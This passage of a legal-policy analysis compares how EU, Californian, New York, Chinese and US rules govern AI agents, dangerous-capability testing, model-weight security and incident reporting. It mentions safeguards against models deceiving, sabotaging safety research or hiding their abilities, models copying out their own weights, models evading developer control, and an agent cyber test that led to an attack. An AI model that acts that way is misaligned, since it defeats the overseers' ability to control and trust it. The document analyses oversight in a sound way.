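Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers the Opinions significant because they treat agents as a subject of governance in their own right, not just as applications built on language models. Caixin emphasised how the Opinions promote adoption. The Opinions support a State Council plan for agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027, and they list 19 typical uses for agents. China has also published seven national standards on how agents connect with one another.

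A notice from the industry ministry has more practical force. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) reports that the notice of 6 November 2026 covers phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with pre-installed agents. The notice calls for risk assessments and more detailed testing before these devices can connect to the telecoms network. It also covers the agents' permissions and how they carry out tasks. Experts have to assess a manufacturer's plan for updating an agent over the internet before the update goes ahead. App developers are to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps.

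The notice adds the device to the things a law can regulate. If a company preinstalls an agent on a phone, the ministry can check it through its control over network access. The notice does not apply in the same way to a coding agent that a developer downloads onto a laptop, even if both agents use the same model.

### Which documents bind?

| Document | Legal force | Main object |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | Binding since March 2022 | Online services that use certain algorithms |
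| Deep synthesis provisions | Binding since January 2023 | Services and the technology suppliers behind them |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding since August 2023 | Services offered to the public |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding since January 2026 | Mainly network operators, with an AI article addressed to the state |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard since November 2025 | Services, with tests of the model |
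| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance, September 2025 | Risks across development and use |
| Draft rules on human-like services | Draft, December 2025 | Companion services |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | Policy document, May 2026 | Agents |
| Draft Measures for Internet Information Services | Draft, July 2026 | Online services |
| Notice on devices with agents | Ministry notice, November 2026 | Devices sold with agents installed |

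### What falls outside

The largest exclusion covers research and internal use. Han Kun (2023) reads the Interim Measures as emphasising services to the domestic public and excluding both. A developer could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and let its own engineers use it as a coding agent without having to file it under the Measures. But a small model in a popular public chatbot may have to go through the whole procedure.

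It is less clear whether the rules cover services for businesses. The definition of a provider includes companies that offer an API, but Article 2 still requires a service to the public. A developer that supplies its model to a few corporate customers under contract could argue that it offers no such service. The rules are also unclear about a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download but runs no service. On a literal reading, the provider is the first company to offer the public a service with those weights.

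Chinese scholars have proposed a law that would address developers more directly, though their draft has no legal force. The draft, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated, names "AI developers, providers, and users" separately and requires each to take technical and management measures for safety. Such a duty could apply while a company was still developing a model and had not yet offered anyone a service.

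## Where can a regulator enforce tests of dangerous capabilities?

As of December 2026, among the laws compared here, only the EU's lets an authority require tests of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, demand the results and run its own tests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. Chinese authorities test services before launch, but mainly for the content the services generate.

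| Law | What the developer must test | In which set-up | Who can check | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | GPAI models with systemic risk | "State of the art"; the Code of Practice adds tools and scaffolds | AI Office can demand results and run tests | Orders to reduce risks, restriction, recall, fines |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered models, before use or release | Developer's choice, allowing for later modifications | Auditor, with the full report open to the Attorney General | No use or release if the risk is unreasonable |
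| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | The public and the state, mostly through summaries | Penalties for breaking the framework |
| China's filing rules | Public services | Model outputs before filtering | Provincial and national internet regulators | No approval to launch |

### The EU's duty to evaluate

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). The article, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, does not list the capabilities to test or set a pass mark. Because the protocols and tools must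 reflect the state of the art, providers have to keep up as testing methods improve.

Point (b) of the same paragraph requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. People can only use a model through a system. A developer that tested its model without tools might argue that it had complied with point (a), but it would struggle to show that it had assessed the risks of a coding agent that can run commands.

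### How the Code of Practice brings in the scaffold

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their evaluations must use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that get a model to show the most it can do. The Code's examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget.

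The Code also sets two minimum standards for elicitation. The provider has to elicit the model's capabilities at least as skilfully as the people who might realistically misuse it. It also has to test the model in the way people are expected to use it, including with the tools and scaffolds of systems that the provider plans or that it knows already run on similar models.

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a software company for its coding agent. If the developer knows that customers build such agents, it has to test the model in a comparable scaffold, but it does not need to copy the company's exact system prompt. These rules treat the scaffold as equipment for testing the model, and they place no testing duty on the software company.

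This works less well when the software company later connects its agent to something unexpected, such as a customer's internal network. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. The Code's standard covers only the integrations a provider knows about, so a provider that knows little about its customers has less to test.

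Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already undergone assessment, or the provider searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Outside testing is valuable because a provider has a commercial interest in low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, but the provider still chooses the evaluator and makes the first decision on whether an exception applies.

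Signatories send the results to the AI Office in a report on the model. Each signatory defines its own levels of acceptable risk in advance and commits to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, so a high score does not automatically block a release.

A company that has not signed the Code is still bound by Article 55, so it must test its models, though it can choose different tests from those in the Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. To fine any provider, signatory or not, the Commission would have to show that the provider breached the Act itself. It could cite the Code as evidence of what the state of the art requires, and a company with weaker tests would have to explain why they were good enough.

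### When the AI Office runs the test

The Commission would normally start by requesting documents. Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, lets it demand a provider's evaluation records and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission makes the request.

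Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives the two permitted grounds:

- The information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the provider complies.
- The AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk category, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel.

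The words "in particular" suggest that the AI Office can use the second ground without waiting for an alert. The first ground may soon apply, because the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. If the companies' answers to its formal requests also fall short, the AI Office can run tests itself.

The European Commission's *Article 92*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses faces a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

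The kind of access an evaluator has determines what a test can show. An evaluator using an ordinary API tests the model with its safety training and often with the provider's filters too. This is a fair test of the product, but it provides much less evidence about what someone could do with stolen weights or after removing the safety training. To test that, an evaluator needs the weights, or at least a version of the model without the safeguards.

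Draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure as well as source code, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The rules would remove most of the doubt about whether "technical means" includes the weights.

Article 92 still covers only the model. The AI Office could test the model in its own scaffold, but if an unrelated software company sells the coding agent, the office would need cooperation from that company or a national authority to test the product itself. A dangerous result gives the Commission grounds to require the provider to reduce the risk or, in serious cases, to restrict or recall the model, but it is not in itself a breach of the Act.

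### From testing to keeping promises in California

SB 1047 would have directly required developers to test covered models before releasing them or using them for anything beyond training and evaluation. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. They could not have used or released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

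From January 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked compliance every year. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the developer would have kept the unredacted audit report and shown it to the Attorney General on request. The state could therefore have checked the tests but, unlike the AI Office, would have had no power to run its own.

SB 53 does not prescribe any test. A large frontier developer writes its own framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, publishes it and has to follow it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) sets out what counts as catastrophic. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of three ways:

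- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The risks SB 53 covers overlap with three of the four in the EU's Code, but SB 53 leaves out harmful manipulation. Its damage threshold is also high. A model that could break into hundreds of small companies might cause serious harm without coming near $1 billion in damage.

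Developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments and describe any third-party evaluations when they release a model. According to Latham & Watkins, they send summaries of their internal assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The National Law Review says they must review the framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failure to publish or update the framework as a possible violation.

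The law therefore makes the developer's promises enforceable but lets the developer decide what to promise. A developer whose framework commits it to testing with tools and large computing budgets has stricter obligations than one whose framework is vague, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer vague wording. But a specific public promise can be easier to enforce than a general standard such as "state of the art".

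New York took a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law instead relies on frameworks that developers publish, as SB 53 does. Its new regulator could still issue detailed rules requiring developers to report their tests more precisely.

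### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI became the first company to be publicly accused of breaking SB 53 about six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying risks.

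The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI denied any violation, saying it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", and called the framework's wording ambiguous. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it had said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed.

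The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had earlier explained SB 1047's amendments for one of its sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The critics have a good point about timing, because a safety framework hardly constrains a release if the developer can settle the framework's meaning in the same document that announces the release. The factual question is harder, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. That autonomy depends partly on the scaffold's memory and control loop and on how long the agent can work during the test, so a low score on a proxy may reflect these settings as well as the model.

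According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, users decide for each project which websites, if any, the agent may visit while it works. A test with internet access switched off would therefore leave out a feature that many users switch on. The card covers such product controls separately from the model's safety training.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 does not empower the office to run its own autonomy test, so any case would depend on the company's records and outside experts.

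### Testing as a source of danger

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, which began with a cybersecurity test. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Its caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A plaintiff can sometimes use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

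The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to get test results without a power like Article 92. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the complaint alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and binding orders to stop the alleged practices. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments, tightening internet restrictions and adding monitoring.

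Fifteen other state attorneys general had already written to OpenAI in August. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they criticised the company for running the test without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its released products. They asked OpenAI to stop evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced exploitation until it could show that it could run them safely.

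This request is in tension with the EU's approach. Filters hide what a model can do, so evaluators have good reason to turn them off when measuring its full capability, and the EU's Code encourages developers to test this way. The two positions are compatible if the developer can contain the model, but the testing duty must then include containment, because a law that required strong elicitation without isolation would make the tests themselves more dangerous.

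### China's pass marks

Unlike the EU and the US states, China has numerical pass marks backed by the regulator's power to withhold approval from a service. But the filing tests measure how a model answers questions rather than what it is capable of. A model that could explain how to attack a power grid would pass the test of refusing harmful requests if it refused to give the explanation. Someone who removed its safety training would then be able to get it. A weak model that could not help with an attack might fail the same test if it answered instead of refusing.

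The questions also do not require a model to carry out a long task with tools. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* does address severe risks, but it is only guidance. A regulator could act on a dangerous answer in the content tests, but the filing rules give it no systematic way to find out whether a coding agent can break into a network.

### How much a larger budget changes the result

Cybersecurity tests provide the best evidence that the same weights can look harmless or dangerous depending on the set-up. The most important setting is often the inference budget, which limits how much a model can compute while it works on a task. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens or in turns (runs of the control loop). The budget is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the model or the scaffold's visible tools.

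The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, allowed models 50 million tokens per attempt at cyber tasks, and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both budgets were much larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical. Older models gained less from the increase. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

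AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. To illustrate what this could mean for a safety decision, it described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds roughly 5.4 points:

success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million).

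Suppose a law treated a 20% success rate as dangerous. This model would pass a test with 10 million tokens, scoring about 17.5%, but the same weights would fail a test with 14 million.

In a separate study, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the operator. Newer weights also made a large difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

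A low token limit is particularly misleading on long tasks, because they reach it first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish this attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast the danger is growing. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, that length doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days with a lower budget. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

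This result reflects the scaffold as well as the model. AISI gave its agents a compaction tool, which condenses earlier work so that a model can keep going within a fixed amount of text. AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, though its comparison of models in similar scaffolds suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. It also warns that its samples are too small for precise success rates and that the pattern may not extend beyond cybersecurity. Results from METR, another evaluator, suggest that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

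### What this means for a test at release

A test result is meaningful only when reported with the budget, tools and scaffold used. AISI recommends that developers report these settings along with the score, and some organisations already do. A law could require it. A regulator would learn more by asking for results at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's limit.

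Cost is a weak reason to limit tests to small token budgets. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Running 100 tasks 10 times each would therefore cost about $10,000, a small fraction of the $100 million training cost that SB 1047 used as a threshold. Harder tasks, larger token budgets, staff and secure facilities would add to the cost, but an attacker who needs only one success can afford to spend far more than a typical test allows.

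Irregular's measure of cost per success would help a regulator compare these costs with the likely harm. It divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $100. The figure usually falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go to attempts that have already failed. Its lowest point is a rough estimate of what an attack would cost someone who knew how to use the model efficiently.

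The results of even a thorough test at release can become outdated while the weights stay the same, because users can buy more tokens and other companies can build better scaffolds. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the AI Act for assuming that the risks of a model or system remain fairly stable after deployment. The criticism applies less to the rules for GPAI models, since the Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout a model's life. The Code also requires signatories to update their reports when they have reason to think their earlier conclusions no longer hold, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

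SB 53 depends more on release. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A larger token budget or another company's scaffold doesn't change the model, so only the developer's own framework could require a new test. China's standard has the same gap because it ties reassessment to important updates to the model.

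## Where is protecting model weights a legal duty?

As of December 2026, EU law is the only law compared here that directly requires developers to protect frontier models against theft. California requires large developers to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. China relies on general network and data laws, which do not mention model weights. The US issued an export control covering only model weights in January 2025, but announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule.

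### Why the duty has to follow the weights

Stolen weights can run in any scaffold. If a law required security only for a coding agent, a company could comply while leaving the same weights unprotected on a research server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, explained why model weights need protection in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Training new weights for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, so the weights are the part a thief can't easily recreate. After a single theft, copies can spread anywhere, and nobody can retrieve them.

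SB 53 defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model transforms inputs into outputs. The US export rule defined "parameters" as "any value learned during training", such as network weights and biases. Both definitions leave out the architecture, the system prompt and the tools. The EU's AI Act doesn't define model weights, although one of its recitals lists them with algorithms, servers and datasets as things to secure.

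These definitions are clear enough for most purposes, but they are harder to apply to quantised models, whose weights have been rounded so that the file takes up less space. The rounded weights are not exactly the ones the model learned, but the copy works almost as well. The export rule mentioned quantisation in a note on models trained abroad, while SB 53 does not address it. A court would probably treat a rounded copy as the same weights, because any other reading would make the duty easy to avoid.

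### What the EU requires

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not specify which attackers providers must protect against or which measures they must take. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, whereas the Code of Practice demands extensive cybersecurity measures.

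Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The Code does not name foreign governments, which are probably the most capable thieves. A provider that expects a government to attack must cover it, but the provider makes that judgement itself.

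The Code sets out more specific measures. Signatories must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the files, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They must also limit who can access the weights and run background checks on staff who might gain access. The Code's insider threats include the model itself, so signatories must isolate it to reduce the risk that it copies its own weights out. They can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, and can phase measures in as the model becomes more capable.

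The duty applies from the model's development until its weights become "publicly available for download" or the provider securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public.

This exemption is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download for free. But it does not specify which capabilities count. A model could be weaker than a public one overall and still be better at finding software vulnerabilities. The exemption also does not require that the public model's own developer released the weights. If a thief posted a frontier model online, on a literal reading its developer's duty to protect it would end, and so would the duty for every less capable model. Signatories are supposed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which is a good argument against that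 reading.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have imposed a direct duty even earlier, requiring developers to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before they started training a covered model. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded groups that often work for governments. The bill therefore came closer than the EU's Code to naming state attackers.

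Developers would also have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of any derivatives they controlled. A shutdown would not have stopped a stolen copy, because the copy is outside the developer's control, so only the cybersecurity duty dealt with theft.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its published framework how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, and to follow that framework. It sets no general standard of reasonable security. As with testing, a developer can comply more easily if its plan is vague.

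SB 53 does not define "unreleased", which could mean that a model is not yet on sale or that its weights are not yet public. The second reading makes more sense because the first would let a developer stop protecting its weights on the day it launched a chatbot, when many more people learn what the model is worth.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to describe reasonable protections against sophisticated attackers. The amended law follows SB 53's approach, although its regulator could use rulemaking to ask for more detail.

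### China's general laws

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. A file of weights fits this definition. The law requires organisations that process data to manage its security at every stage and take suitable technical measures. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to prevent theft and leaks of data, and to take stricter measures for more important networks.

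These duties do not depend on training compute or on whether a company offers a service to the public. Unlike the rules on generative AI, they can therefore cover a model that never leaves the company. But they treat weights much like any other valuable file. The Data Security Law has stricter duties for "important data", including regular risk assessments, but it is unclear whether a frontier model's weights qualify.

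### The US export control on weights

The US rule of January 2025 added model weights, as entry 4E091, to the list of goods and technology that need an export licence. The entry covered weights trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning. It also applied to models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US controls. By default, the Bureau of Industry and Security would refuse licences for exports to countries outside a group of 18 allies that included Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.

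The control applied to the weights, not to the systems built on them. Under the rule, a company could still sell access to its most advanced model anywhere through an API or an app, as long as it stored the weights in an approved place. Among these laws, this is the clearest example of a duty that treats the model separately from the service.

Under the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (AGORA, 2025), exporters could use a licence exception for companies based in allied countries, but only if the facility holding the weights met security conditions. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the facility every year, and the weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface connected to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a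 narrow, carefully reviewed API.

The 500-billion-parameter model used earlier as an example shows what this means. At two bytes per weight, the file is 10^12 bytes, and six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds:

10^12 ÷ (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

A user who receives 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, uses about 400 bytes a second. About 160 simultaneous users would exceed the limit, so almost any commercial service would have needed the stricter kind of interface. The EU's Code also mentions limits on output rates but sets no figure.

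The conditions had a large gap because export law regulates transfers. A developer that kept its weights in its own US data centre generally had no duty under the rule to protect them from burglars or hackers.

### How the rule ended

The US Commerce Department said in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the export rule and planned to rescind it, though many accounts say the US withdrew the rule that month. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the press release was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the export rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against it.

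The department withdrew a draft rule on worldwide permits for AI chips in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In November it issued a new rule, which took effect on the 19th and requires licences for some data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions chips and servers but not weights.

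An investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the Commerce Department has formally repealed the 2025 rule. If so, the rule's entry for weights has also been repealed, and nothing appears to have replaced it. The US has moved from controlling both chips and weights to controlling only chips. Chip controls slow a rival that wants to train its own model, but they do not stop one from stealing a finished model.

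### Four hard cases

**Published weights.** A developer can end its duty to secure a model's weights under the EU's Code by publishing them, and SB 53's wording doesn't cover published weights. The export rule excluded them too, because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". It also excluded closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the capability of the best published model. Signatories to the EU's Code may still release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. California has no comparable test beyond the developer's own framework, and the dispute over SB 1047 showed that open-weight developers strongly oppose one.

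A fine-tuned adapter consists of values learned in training, so it fits the export rule's definition of parameters. But the software company that trains one is usually not a provider under the EU's one-third criterion or a frontier developer under SB 53, and neither law requires it to protect the file. This gap is small if the original weights are secret, because the adapter is useless without them. It is more serious if those weights are public and the adapter adds a dangerous skill.

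The export rule had an allowance for further training of published weights. If N is the number of operations needed to match the best published model, the allowance was 2 × 10^25 operations or 0.25 × N, whichever was larger. For N = 6 × 10^25, the allowance was the fixed 2 × 10^25, and for N = 2 × 10^26 it was 5 × 10^25. Training an ordinary adapter would take far fewer operations than either amount.

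Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. If the smaller model stays below the compute thresholds, its weights have no specific legal protection in California or New York, or in the EU unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. An outsider can also buy access to a frontier model and train a rival on its answers. This copies some of the frontier model's abilities without taking its weights, so even perfect weight security would not prevent it.

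**Weights held by a cloud host.** The AI Act places the duty on the model's provider, even if the weights are on another company's servers. Signatories must list those servers in their registers, so in practice a provider must write security terms into its contract with the host. SB 53 also places no duty on the host. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might train a covered model and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. The export rule included a warning that cloud companies should ask whether certain foreign-owned customers planned to send their finished weights abroad. China's general laws have the advantage of not tying the duty to the model's developer, so they cover the host directly as a company that operates a network and stores data.

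### Acting before a theft

Nobody can retrieve stolen weights, so a power to punish poor security after a theft is much less useful than a power to correct it beforehand.

| Regime | Before a theft | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office can demand security records, and the Commission can fine a provider for inadequate protection | Same powers, but a recall affects only the provider's own product |
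| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly audit, and the Attorney General could have sought a court order | Civil penalties if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Penalties for breaking the developer's own framework | Same |
| US export rule (reportedly repealed) | Refusal of a licence, or security conditions on weights stored abroad | Penalties for exporters that broke the rules |
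| China's general laws | Orders to fix serious security risks, and fines | Higher fines for a large leak |

The EU's written rules give it the strongest position. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework before release, and their later report on the model must describe the Security Goal and every measure taken to meet it. The AI Office is already using its power to request information, and its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security.

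California's Attorney General could also act before a theft, but first needs evidence that a company has broken its framework. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect their cybersecurity. This is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker, but it makes outsiders unlikely to notice when a company breaks its framework. SB 53 also counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state may not learn of a theft until it is too late to prevent that harm.

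## Who must monitor an AI after release and report incidents?

EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable models to monitor how their AI performs after release and report serious incidents to an authority. California requires frontier developers to report incidents, which it defines narrowly, but not to monitor their models after release. New York will require much the same from January 2027. In China, companies that offer AI services to the public must check for illegal content and report it, while general cybersecurity and privacy laws cover other failures.

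### Why monitoring is a separate duty

A company that monitors its AI keeps collecting data on how it performs and looks for signs of trouble. A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed.

Some failures never become serious enough to report as incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money over the month. No single sale was serious enough to report under any of these laws, but anyone following the accounts could have seen the pattern of unprofitable sales.

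Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident. A company that looks for problems will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't, which gives companies a reason not to look unless the law also requires monitoring.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider needs a written plan for this monitoring and uses the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, for at least six months, keep the automatic logs they control.

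A recital of the EU AI Act adds that monitoring should, where relevant, cover how the system interacts with other AI systems and software. This applies well to agents, which often rely on other companies' tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers incidents. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

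- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

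It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter of the Act from these two articles. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats the articles as applicable since August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the delayed chapter also contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

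### Providers of the most capable models

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires the provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It does not specify a number of days. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, as the European Commission acknowledges.

The Code of Practice fills both gaps for companies that have signed it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to monitor each model from its release until they withdraw it from the market. They can do this by collecting user feedback, logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and checking public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. In most cases they must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

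The Code's deadlines for a first report are close to those in Article 73:

| Harm | Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Provider of a model with systemic risk (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
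| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, and Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider finds that its system probably caused the harm. The time limits under Article 73 start when the provider (or in some cases the deployer) learns of the incident, but those under the Code start when the model provider learns that its model was involved, which could be weeks later.

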